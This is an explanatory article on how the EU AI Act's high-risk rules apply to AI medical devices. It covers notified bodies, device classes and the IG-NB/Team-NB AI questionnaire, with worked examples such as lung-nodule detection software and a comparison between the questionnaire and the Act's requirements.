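# The IG-NB AI questionnaire and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices

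## Who checks medical AI in the EU, and when it counts as high-risk

European notified bodies use the IG-NB AI questionnaire to assess medical devices that use artificial intelligence. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against EU law before they go on sale. IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies for medical devices, wrote the earlier versions alone. Since November 2024 it has published the questionnaire with Team-NB, the European association of such bodies. The questions are based on EU medical device law. A newer law, the Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or AI Act), sets further requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, its strictest category short of a ban. Those requirements will apply to most medical AI from 2 August 2028. Whether they apply to a particular device depends mainly on Article 6(1), which builds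 on the older device rules.

### Notified bodies and device classes

Two regulations govern medical devices in the EU. The MDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) covers devices in the ordinary sense, from wheelchairs to pacemakers and CT scanners, along with software that has a medical purpose of its own. The IVDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/746) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine samples such as blood or tissue outside the body. Under both, the manufacturer has to show that a device is safe and performs as intended before selling it. This procedure is the conformity assessment. (The AI Act's word for the manufacturer is "provider".)

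For the simplest devices, the manufacturer does the assessment alone, which people in the industry call self-certification. It compiles the technical documentation (the file of evidence about the device), signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. For riskier devices, the manufacturer must engage a notified body, which audits the quality management system (the documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring products), examines the technical documentation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Without the certificate, the device cannot carry the CE mark. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, but a national authority supervises it and can withdraw its designation.

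A device's risk class determines whether a notified body must assess it. The MDR has Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Devices in Class IIa and above need a notified body. A Class I device needs one only if it is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument, and then only for those aspects. The IVDR's classes run from A to D, and all devices except non-sterile Class A devices need a notified body.

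MDCG 2025-6, the Medical Device Coordination Group's questions and answers on applying the device laws and the AI Act together, notes that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI (MDCG, 2025). For high-risk systems, the AI Act addresses these risks with requirements on training data, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things, and it extends risk management to fundamental rights. The MDR and IVDR still apply in full.

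### The Article 6(1) test

Not every AI device under the MDR is high-risk, contrary to a common shorthand. The software must be an AI system, and it must meet both conditions in Article 6(1), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints as amended in its *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In practice, a manufacturer works through three questions.

1. **Is the software an AI system?** Under Article 3(1) an AI system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A neural network trained on scans does this. A calculator that applies a dosing formula written out by a programmer does not. The definition mentions systems that adapt after deployment but does not require adaptation, so a model that the manufacturer freezes before sale still counts.

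2. **Is the AI system itself a medical device, or a safety component of one?** In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is a product in its own right if it reaches the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, the MDR and IVDR among them. A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property.

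3. **Must the device undergo third-party conformity assessment?** The MDR or IVDR class gives the answer.

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if all three answers are yes. Otherwise, it may still be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list of uses.

For the third question MDCG 2025-6 offers a table, which its authors call non-exhaustive:

| Device | Notified body involved? | Article 6(1) conditions fulfilled? |
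|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I (non-sterile, non-measuring, not reusable surgical) | No | No |
| MDR Class I (sterile, measuring or reusable surgical) | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Class IIa, IIb, III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR Class A (non-sterile) | No | No |
| IVDR Class A (sterile) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR Class B, C, D | Yes | Yes |
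| In-house devices under Article 5(5) MDR/IVDR | No | No |

Self-certified Class I devices, non-sterile Class A diagnostics and in-house devices fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices because no notified body assesses them. In-house devices are those that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself.

A "yes" in the last column applies only if the answer to the second question is also "yes". A Class IIb machine can contain an AI feature that is neither a device nor a safety component, and that feature is not high-risk, whatever the machine's class.

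The document is also not legally binding and does not express the official position of the European Commission, although the MDCG and the AI Board, both made up of member state representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. It predates the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, but the table still holds because the amendment did not change the two conditions of Article 6(1). *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, still listed the document as current in August 2026.

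### Why the label does not raise the device class

According to the MDCG, a device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines whether its AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, and the AI Act has no effect on the class. A Class IIa product therefore does not move up to IIb or III once the AI Act applies. The device classes grade the danger to patients in several steps, while Article 6(1) uses the class only to decide whether the system is high-risk. As a result, a Class IIa program and a Class III implant with an AI safety component are both labelled high-risk.

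For Class IIa and IIb devices, a notified body examines the technical documentation of representative samples rather than of every product, and these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. Manufacturers of low-class devices are still subject to the AI Act's prohibitions in Article 5 and its transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, because these do not depend on device class.

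### Software that flags lung nodules

Suppose a company sells software that uses a trained neural network to mark possible lung nodules on chest CT scans. Nodules are small growths that are usually harmless but are sometimes early cancers. A radiologist still reads every scan and decides what happens next.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR determines the software's class. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Class IIa is too low here because a missed nodule can delay cancer treatment and a false mark can lead to a biopsy or an operation.

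Class IIb is the better classification because a radiologist reads every scan, though there is an argument for Class III since untreated lung cancer kills. Under MDCG 2019-11, the MDCG's separate guidance on software, the class depends on both how serious the condition is and what part the software's information plays in the decision. Software that makes the diagnosis in a critical condition belongs in Class III, while software that aids the diagnosis in such a condition belongs in IIb. The case for Class III would be strong if the manufacturer intended the software to clear scans that no radiologist would see.

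The dispute doesn't affect whether the software is high-risk under the AI Act, because Classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. The software is an AI system, it is itself the device, and it must undergo third-party assessment, so it is high-risk. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reported the same view from Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird. Lölfing cited software that analyses scans as an example of AI that is itself the device, and put the high-risk threshold at roughly Class IIa and above.

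### A self-certified app

Rule 11 leaves some software in Class I, though not much. The MDCG's software guidance has given the example of an app that predicts fertile days for a woman trying to conceive. If such an app uses a trained model, it is both an AI system and a medical device, but it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) because the manufacturer can certify it without outside assessment.

Whether the app is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. If the company marketed the same app for contraception, it would fall into Class IIb under the MDR and become high-risk, even with no change to the code.

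### A convenience feature inside a scanner

A CT scanner emits ionising radiation and falls into Class IIb, so the answer to the third question is yes. Suppose its console includes an AI feature that learns how each radiographer likes to arrange the images on the screen. The feature has no medical purpose and is not a device in itself, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component.

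The original AI Act left the meaning of "safety function" open. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, keeps both limbs of the old definition and explains the first. A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or to property. It is also one if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 then apply the definition:

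- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** brings a system back in if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the third question. A product that needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio spectrum, does not meet that condition.

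The screen-layout feature falls under paragraph 1a. If it fails, the radiographer rearranges the windows by hand. The feature is not a safety component, so the scanner's notified body does not have to assess it as a high-risk AI system.

An AI that positions the patient table automatically may also exist only to save time, and the manufacturer may describe it that way. But a malfunction could trap a patient's arm, or centre the body wrongly so that the scan has to be repeated with a second dose of radiation. Paragraph 1b then applies, and the feature is a safety component. The European Commission's draft treats an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance similarly. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The draft also requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure. A manufacturer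 who relies on paragraph 1a should therefore keep an analysis of what happens when the feature fails, since calling it a "convenience" in a brochure doesn't show whether its failure would be dangerous.

Paragraph 1c does not help the scanner's manufacturer, because the scanner's risks to patients are the reason it needs a notified body. The same applies to sterile Class I devices, since a lapse in sterility is a risk to health.

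The definition mentions danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A pure convenience feature whose failure could damage equipment but hurt nobody therefore doesn't seem to count as high-risk, though no court has ruled on this.

The Commission's guidelines would be the natural place to settle such points, but they are not final. Article 6(5) required them by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May, before the amendment became law, so the draft quotes the old definition. Its explanation of "safety function", however, closely resembles the wording that the legislators adopted. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that adoption was planned for the end of 2026, but no final version had appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification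 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### High-risk through Annex III

A device that does not meet Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. The most important of these for medicine is emergency patient triage. Triage software that a company sells as a Class IIa device or higher already meets Article 6(1). A triage tool that a hospital builds for its own emergency department does not, because in-house devices need no notified body, but Annex III still covers its use.

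Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and a tool that ranks emergency patients is unlikely to qualify even if it does no profiling. For triage systems that are high-risk only through Annex III, the MDCG refers to a conformity assessment by internal control, again without a notified body.

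### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for devices under Article 6(1) were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Union amended the Act to move the date to 2 August 2028, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, so the hospital with its own triage tool has eight months less to prepare than the maker of the lung-nodule software.

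Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to devices already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the date of application. This provision applies to a device's type and model rather than to each individual copy. If the company lawfully supplies its nodule software to one hospital in 2027, it may go on selling the same version to others after August 2028 without new certification under the AI Act.

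It is less certain how long that protection lasts for software. The amendment's recitals grant it as long as the design "remains unchanged" and withdraw it upon "any significant change". A small update changes the design but may not be significant, and Article 3 does not define a significant change. A manufacturer who plans to retrain the model on new scans therefore cannot be sure of keeping the exemption.

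For high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, the protection lasts only until 2 August 2030. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by then, even if the design never changes. A deployer is a person or body, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system under its authority. The AI Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether a public hospital is one. A manufacturer with public hospitals among its customers would do well to plan for the 2030 deadline.

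## What the questionnaire asks and how to answer it

The questionnaire contains about 190 questions, which apply the general requirements of the MDR and IVDR to devices that use AI.

### Origins and current version

IG-NB released the first public version, numbered Version 2, on 6 November 2020. The alliance had ten members at the end of 2023, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Interessengemeinschaft der Benannten Stellen für Medizinprodukte in Deutschland (IG-NB)*, 2026). The last version it wrote alone was 5.1, but the date of that version is uncertain. Bayern Innovativ's *AI meets Medtech*, a Bavarian guide for small manufacturers based on Version 5.1, dates it to December 2021, while the University of Marburg's reading list, *Begleitliteratur zur tabellarischen Übersicht*, cites an edition of June 2022.

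In August 2022 the MDCG asked notified bodies to develop common guidance for manufacturers preparing their applications. The request is in Section 16 of MDCG 2022-14, a position paper on the shortage of notified body capacity. Team-NB and IG-NB responded with *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). The two associations adopted it as joint Version 1 on 14 November 2024, replacing Version 5.1.

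Much of the questionnaire's content already appeared in *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019), which has a checklist with the same sequence of stages and many nearly identical items. The Johner Institute, Christian Johner's consultancy, says in *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* that both the IG-NB and the Team-NB questionnaires are based on this guideline. The consultancy has an interest in saying so, and the questionnaire does not list the guideline among its references, but a comparison of the texts supports the claim. The guideline and the questionnaire explain the process-oriented approach in almost the same sentence, and Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad, who represented the notified body TÜV SÜD in 2019, co-wrote both documents. The guideline is still useful because it includes comments on suitable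 evidence, which the questionnaire rarely does.

Team-NB and IG-NB announced a comprehensive revision of the questionnaire to cover the AI Act's specific requirements, but it does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, Team-NB (2024) still offered Version 1 on its website and said the revision was still to come. The Johner Institute's overview, updated on 12 November 2026, lists no newer version.

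### Status and structure

The questionnaire is not mandatory. Team-NB and IG-NB consider the questions best practice and do not claim that the list is complete. But manufacturers can hardly ignore it, since notified bodies use it. Bayern Innovativ tells companies to expect these or similar questions at audits and to keep documented answers to all the relevant ones in the product file.

The requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes rather than to the product. For example, the questionnaire asks how the manufacturer derived its target for sensitivity (the share of real nodules that the software finds) but does not set one.

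Each item is a question followed by references to law or standards. For example, one question is whether the manufacturer has assessed the risks if the system is unavailable. Its references are to Annex I of the MDR, Annex I of the IVDR and a clause of EN 62304, the standard on the life cycle of medical software.

Some items have only a "/" where the questionnaire would otherwise cite a law or standard, so these questions rest on IG-NB's own view of good practice. Most of the questions on labelling data and evaluating models are of this kind, although some also list "supplementary" standards on AI in general. Questions marked "/" are not optional. A notified body can still link them to the MDR's general requirement to develop software according to the state of the art, but the manufacturer has more room to defend a different method.

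The question numbering restarts in most sections, and in two of them it begins at 9. An answer should therefore cite the section as well as the question number, as in "6.4.3, question 7".

### The stages in order

The table follows the questionnaire's order and shortens the questions. The last column lists the document where an assessor would normally look for the answer. European law does not require a separate AI file, as Johner and Molnar point out, so the manufacturer can put the evidence in documents it already keeps.

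| Stage | Telling question | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Competences | Which AI skills does each role need, and do records show that people have them? | List of roles and skills; training records |
| Intended use | Which parts of the medical purpose depend on AI, and for which patients? | Statement of intended purpose |
| Risk inputs | What are the alternatives to AI? What happens if someone uses the device on other patients? | Clinical evaluation; risk management file |
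| Software requirements | What does the software do when an input does not meet the specification? | Software requirements specification; test reports |
| AI-specific security | Which attacks on the model are possible, and what reduces the risk? | Security risk assessment |
| Data | Why is the number of records sufficient? | Data management plan |
| Model development | How does the manufacturer keep test data out of training? | Model development report |
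| Instructions for use | For which patients or data is the product unsuitable? | Instructions for use |
| Usability | Do users check the results or trust them blindly? | Usability evaluation report |
| Clinical evaluation | Does the device achieve its expected benefit against criteria set in advance? | Clinical evaluation report |
| Release | Did the manufacturer carry out everything in its risk management plan? | Risk management report |
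| Installation | How does the manufacturer ensure that customers receive exactly the intended version? | Configuration management procedure |
| Post-market surveillance | At what threshold will the manufacturer act? Do data in the field still resemble the training data? | Post-market surveillance plan |
| Decommissioning | Who uninstalls the software, and what happens to the data? | Decommissioning plan |

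The competence questions cover developers and every other role directly or indirectly concerned with AI. Johner and Molnar's examples include testers, support staff and physicians.

Many of the 17 questions in the section on risk inputs are about what happens when actual conditions differ from the specification, such as different users, patients or scanner settings. Another is about "performative prediction", where a model's output changes the outcome it predicts. If a program warns that a patient will deteriorate, doctors may treat the patient earlier and prevent the deterioration. The warning then looks like an error in the data, and a manufacturer who retrains the model on those data may make the model worse.

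The security questions supplement separate questionnaires on ordinary cybersecurity. Conventional attacks mostly exploit coding mistakes, which a manufacturer can correct, whereas attacks on AI usually exploit weaknesses in the algorithm itself, which are difficult or impossible to remove. An attacker may corrupt the training data (poisoning) or alter an input, perhaps invisibly, so that the model produces a wrong output (evasion). The questionnaire also covers the whole supply chain, including cloud services.

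One of the questions on post-market surveillance is whether the "ground truth" is still current. For the lung-nodule software, this is the standard experts used to decide what counted as a nodule in the training scans. If medical opinion changes, the software can become outdated even though it works exactly as it did when it was sold.

### Two answers for the lung-nodule software

Section 6.1.4 asks whether the manufacturer has listed alternatives to AI and compared their benefit, safety and performance. It then asks whether the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risks of AI. A weak answer would be: "Yes. Deep learning is the state of the art in image analysis and outperforms older methods." This answer names no alternative, gives no measurement and does not address the risks.

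A strong answer might read as follows (all figures in these sample answers are invented):

> We compared three ways of reading 500 CT scans from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists working alone found 78% of the nodules that an expert panel had confirmed. They found 82% with conventional software that searches for round, dense shapes, and 90% with our network. False marks rose from 1.1 per scan with the conventional software to 1.4 with ours, and radiologists needed about 20 seconds longer per scan. We judge that the benefit of finding more nodules outweighs this burden. The network missed more nodules on scans with thick slices, so the software rejects those scans. Details are in the clinical evaluation report, section 5, and the risk management file, risks 14 to 17.

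An assessor can check each statement in this answer, including the unfavourable ones. The Johner Institute recommends this kind of comparison, with both classic techniques and other machine learning models. It would add robustness, repeatability and interpretability to the measures.

Bayern Innovativ's guide uses an invented example to show why a single favourable number is not enough. In it, AI reads lung X-rays 30% faster and has a 10% higher positive predictive value, but its negative predictive value is 15% lower, so an all-clear from the software is less reliable. A manufacturer with these results would have to explain why patients are still better off.

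The second question, in section 6.4.3, asks the manufacturer to justify its final choice of model and in particular to explain why it did not use simpler, more interpretable ones. The reference is "/". A weak answer would be: "Neural networks are black boxes by nature, but they are more accurate." The Johner Institute advises auditors not to accept such sweeping statements any longer. A strong answer reports an attempt to use something simpler:

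> We also trained a decision tree that sorts suspicious spots by diameter, density and edge shape. At the same rate of false marks on the validation data, the tree found 79% of nodules and the network 91%. Most of the nodules that only the network found lay against blood vessels or the chest wall, where diameter and edge shape are hard to measure. The network's decisions come without explanations, so the software marks the position of each finding for the radiologist to check. The details are in section 7 of the model development report.

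The comparison uses validation data, which developers set aside for choosing between models. If they used the test data for this choice, the final test would no longer be independent. If the tree had instead found 90%, the manufacturer would have had little reason to prefer a network that nobody can inspect.

### Devices that keep learning in use

Some AI systems continue to learn from new data after sale. Under IG-NB's earlier wording, quoted in *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023), these dynamic systems were not certifiable, while static AI was certifiable in principle. Under the joint version, which is less strict, notified bodies do not currently consider self-learning devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of the validation described in the technical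 documentation.

A manufacturer has to validate software before selling it, and the notified body examines that validation, but learning generally changes the device's performance. Suppose the nodule software adjusted itself whenever a radiologist deleted a mark. After a few months, each hospital would have a different program, and the notified body would have assessed none of them. If a hospital's radiologists deleted marks too readily, its program might even have learned to miss small cancers. A change that exceeds a certain threshold may require a new conformity assessment, so a device that changes every day could need one constantly.

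A locked model avoids this problem because the manufacturer locks it before sale and it does not change in use, so hospitals use the version the manufacturer tested. The manufacturer can still collect new scans, retrain the model in-house and validate the result before releasing it as an update. Locking does not guarantee a certificate, because the notified body decides case by case. Taylor Wessing's *Künstlich intelligente Medizinprodukte* (2023) reported that IG-NB also wanted individual decisions on static models whose results come without an explanation.

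The questionnaire does not specify which measures would make a self-learning device acceptable, but in the 2019 guideline Johner and Molnar expected the manufacturer to consider a way of resetting the system to a known state, and to show with numbers that continuous learning gives a better balance of risk and benefit than a static model. The nodule software could, for instance, test every adjustment on a fixed set of scans and restore the previous version if sensitivity fell below the validated level. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy a notified body. For most small companies, it is probably better to follow Bayern Innovativ's advice and first ask whether the device needs to keep learning.

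### Where answers usually fail

Most of the questions begin with "Does the manufacturer", so it is easy to answer with only a yes. The assessor cannot use that answer without the document, its version and the relevant section. A yes can also do harm if the document describes something else.

Manufacturers also leave out their suppliers. The questionnaire's requirements also cover outsourced processes, and the manufacturer must include documentation of the outsourced responsibilities in its application. For example, if an outside firm labels the scans for the nodule software, the manufacturer needs that firm's training records and labelling checks. These are much easier to obtain if the contract requires them from the start.

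Questions that do not apply also need an answer. Several, for example, concern tabular data and are irrelevant to a device that analyses CT images. Johner and Molnar ask manufacturers to explain why a question does not apply, at least when the reason is not obvious, because a blank could also mean that the manufacturer overlooked the question.

According to the Johner Institute, many start-ups begin with the data and never validate the software and processes they use to collect and prepare it. They make this mistake before they open the questionnaire, and in the worst case they cannot use the data or the models and have to start again.

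### What process questions can and cannot settle

The process-based approach can find errors that are not apparent from a good test result. Johner and Molnar describe a model that learns from several CT images of one patient and recognises the patient, perhaps by a broken rib, rather than the disease. If the test data also include images of that patient, the score will be high but meaningless. Asking how the manufacturer divided the data can reveal the problem. Process questions also suit very different products, whereas no single accuracy threshold would make sense for both nodule detection and a blood test.

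A manufacturer can answer every question well and still have a device that is not good enough. The questionnaire requires quantitative criteria derived from the intended use and the state of the art. This guards against a mistake that the Johner Institute often sees, in which companies declare whatever performance their model reached, but somebody still has to choose the number. In an example from the 2019 guideline, 95% of radiologists must be able to detect a cancer with the product, so the algorithm needs a sensitivity of 97%. An assessor can check whether the 97% follows from the 95%, but the questionnaire doesn't provide a way to decide whether 95% is enough.

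The same problem arises when performance differs between patients. The questionnaire asks for separate results for different features where applicable. If the nodule software found 92% of nodules in men and 84% in women, a good answer would disclose the gap, but no item specifies how large a gap is acceptable. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) criticised the lack of guidance on how notified bodies should assess equitable performance, and questioned whether they were equipped to review large datasets and opaque algorithms.

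Without common thresholds, much depends on the individual assessor, and two competent notified bodies could reach different decisions from the same answers. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026), a scoping review, found repeated complaints that too few notified bodies can assess AI devices. It also describes a conflict between notified bodies' public role and their position as businesses competing for customers.

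A manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by setting its acceptance criteria before the final test and recording the clinical reasons for them. It can also discuss the criteria with the notified body before submission, in what Bayern Innovativ calls a structured dialogue. The law permits these meetings, where the notified body gives practical advice on the application and the audit.

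## Where the questionnaire meets the AI Act, and where it falls short

The questionnaire by Team-NB and IG-NB contains no official mapping to the AI Act. The table below compares the two texts, using the amended wording of the Act that Osborne Clarke reprints. Question numbers are in brackets.

| AI Act duty | Matching questions | What the answers already show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
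| Suitable, representative data: Article 10(2)(b), (e), (h), 10(3), 10(4) | 6.3.1 (9–17), 6.3.4 (12, 13) | Number, source and selection of records; why they represent the patients | Original purpose of collecting personal data |
| Data preparation and labelling: Article 10(2)(c), (d) | 6.3.2, 6.3.3 | How the labels came about, who made them and who checked them | Little |
| Independent test data: Articles 3(32) and 10 | 6.3.1 (19), 6.4.1 (4, 5, 7) | How the manufacturer split the data and ruled out leakage | Little |
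| Bias: Articles 10(2)(f), (g) and 4a | 6.1.2 (4–6), 6.3.1 (15, 16), 6.4.3 (2, 3, 5) | Differences in safety and performance between groups | Fundamental rights; conditions for using sensitive data |
| Transparency: Article 13 | 6.5.2 | Purpose, limits, residual risks, factors that reduce performance | Accuracy figures in every case; oversight measures; logs; planned changes |
| Human oversight: Article 14 | 6.1.2 (1), 6.2.2 (2), 6.5.3 (1–3) | Who the users are; whether they understand and check the results | Overriding and stopping the system |
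| Automatic logs: Article 12 | 7.2 (7, 11) | A plan for collecting field data and detecting drift | Recording of events by the device itself |

The missing evidence belongs in the existing technical file, because Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single set of technical documentation covering both the Act and the MDR or IVDR. The MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to combine their testing, reporting and documentation.

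### Data governance

The questionnaire overlaps most with the AI Act on data. Under Article 10(3), training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Section 6.3.1 asks for the number of records, the criteria for including them, their sources and the reasons for thinking they represent the target population. Question 15 asks the same about subgroups of patients, and section 6.3.3 covers missing values and outliers.

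According to the MDCG, the device laws require robust and representative clinical data for evaluating a device, while Article 10 adds detailed rules on the data used to build it. Because the questionnaire already covers training data, a manufacturer with good answers has done much of what Article 10 requires. The MDCG lists what the data should represent, including patients' age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition, the environment of use and the "measurement inputs", which for CT software would include the scanner. The MDCG expects to develop advice specific to medical devices once the Commission has adopted general guidelines.

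Article 3(32) of the AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance. Section 6.4.1 of the questionnaire asks how the manufacturer split its data and kept test data out of training. Section 6.3.1 asks the manufacturer to rule out label leakage, where the input gives away the answer. For example, if radiologists had drawn arrows beside the nodules on some scans, the network might learn to find arrows. The AI Act does not name label leakage, but a test on scans with arrows could not confirm how the software performs on scans without them.

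Five of the eight labelling questions in section 6.3.2 cite no law or standard. They cover how the manufacturer derived the labels from the intended use, what procedure and criteria it set, how many people labelled the data and what training they had, and whether those people remain able and willing to do it well. The other three cite only BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide to risk management for machine learning. Article 10(2)(c) of the AI Act now provides a legal basis, because it lists annotation and labelling among the operations that need appropriate data governance. Article 10(2)(d), which covers assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, fits the question about deriving labels from the intended use.

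From August 2028, a labelling procedure will be a legal requirement for manufacturers of high-risk devices rather than just good practice. They can still argue about the details, because the Act does not specify how many radiologists must label a scan or how to check their work.

The questionnaire asks about data sources, consent and the withdrawal of consent, but not about "the original purpose of the data collection", which Article 10(2)(b) covers for personal data. Hospitals usually take CT scans to diagnose patients rather than to train software. The manufacturer should record the original purpose for each source, together with its legal ground for reusing the scans under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An extra column or two in the list of data sources would probably be enough.

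The questionnaire also falls short on fundamental rights. Its bias questions are about safety and performance, and most of their references are to the MDR, the IVDR and EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Article 10(2)(f) also covers biases that harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppose the training data for the nodule software included nobody with a severe spinal deformity, so the software rejects such patients' scans. It produces no wrong results, and a radiologist reads the scans as usual, so the manufacturer may rate the problem as minor in its risk management file. But a group of disabled patients goes without a benefit that others receive. It is uncertain whether a court would call this discrimination, but the manufacturer has to examine it.

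### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A manufacturer can compare results between groups only if it knows which patients belong to them. Some of this information, such as ethnic origin, falls into the "special categories" of personal data, which EU law protects most strictly. Article 4a, which the European Union inserted in 2026 to replace Article 10(5), allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, to the extent strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Besides complying with the GDPR, the provider must meet six conditions:

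1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict the re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
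6. The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Section 6.3.1 asks about pseudonymisation and the protection of patient data, which covers parts of conditions 2 and 3. No question covers the others.

The duty to delete may make it harder to answer other parts of the questionnaire well. Section 5.2 asks for retention periods for data sets, and section 6.4.4 asks whether the manufacturer can reproduce its test results. A manufacturer that has deleted the data on its patients' ethnic origin cannot rerun a comparison between ethnic groups. It could keep the counts for each group, the code and a dated report, but it is uncertain whether a notified body would accept these instead. Condition 4 may also prevent the manufacturer from sending the data to an outside statistician, because Article 4a does not define who counts as another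 party.

Manufacturers can use Article 4a before 2028. According to the amendment's recitals, the legislators wanted it to apply earlier so that providers could lawfully look for bias while preparing for the high-risk rules.

### Transparency

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use. Section 6.5.2 of the questionnaire covers much of the list, including the intended purpose, the residual risks and the way the manufacturer makes updates. But questions 12 to 14 begin with "If useful", and the AI Act does not always leave that choice:

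- **Training data (question 12).** Article 13(3)(b)(vi) requires specifications for the input data, or other relevant information on "the training, validation and testing data sets used", but only "when appropriate". This is close to "if useful", although the manufacturer has to consider all three kinds of data.
- **Model or algorithms (question 13).** Article 13(3) does not require the instructions to describe the algorithm. Where applicable, they must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". A radiologist probably learns more from a display of why the software marked a spot than from the number of layers in the network.
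- **Quality criteria (question 14).** Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the level of accuracy and its metrics without any qualification, and Article 15(3) repeats the duty. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer of the nodule software cannot leave its sensitivity out of the instructions because it considers the figure unhelpful.

Question 15, on factors that can reduce performance, has no "if useful" and closely matches the rest of Article 13(3)(b)(ii).

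Section 6.5.2 omits several other items in Article 13(3), including performance for specific groups of people (when appropriate), human oversight measures, changes the manufacturer planned in advance, the device's expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The performance figures for each group may already be in the model development report, because section 6.4.3 asks for them, but the manufacturer also has to give them to the hospital in the instructions for use.

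The MDCG warns against equating the AI Act's "deployer" with the "user" in device law. If a radiologist is the user, the hospital is the deployer, so the instructions must also make sense to the people who buy, install and monitor the software. The MDCG also says that transparency requirements are "not optional design features" and that the conformity assessment has to verify them.

### Human oversight

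Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies.** The questionnaire covers this in part. Section 6.1.2 asks about users' training and the level of human oversight, and section 6.5.3 asks whether they understand the instructions. The questions on detecting failures, in sections 6.2.1 and 6.2.3, are mainly about what the system can detect rather than what a person would notice.
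- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.** Section 6.5.3 asks whether users check the results or trust the product blindly. A usability test can reveal the problem before sale, but the manufacturer also needs a way to keep users aware of it afterwards, such as training.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** The questionnaire covers this well. Section 6.5.3 asks whether users recognise and understand the results, and section 6.2.2 asks whether they need to see an indication of output quality.
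- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** No question covers this.
- **(e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.** No question covers this either. The closest is in section 6.1.4, on the risks if the system is unavailable, and a good answer to it would help to show that stopping is safe.

The manufacturer of the nodule software can fill both gaps fairly easily. The radiologist can delete a mark or read the scan with the marks hidden, and the hospital can switch the software off without interrupting the examination. The manufacturer still has to describe and test these controls.

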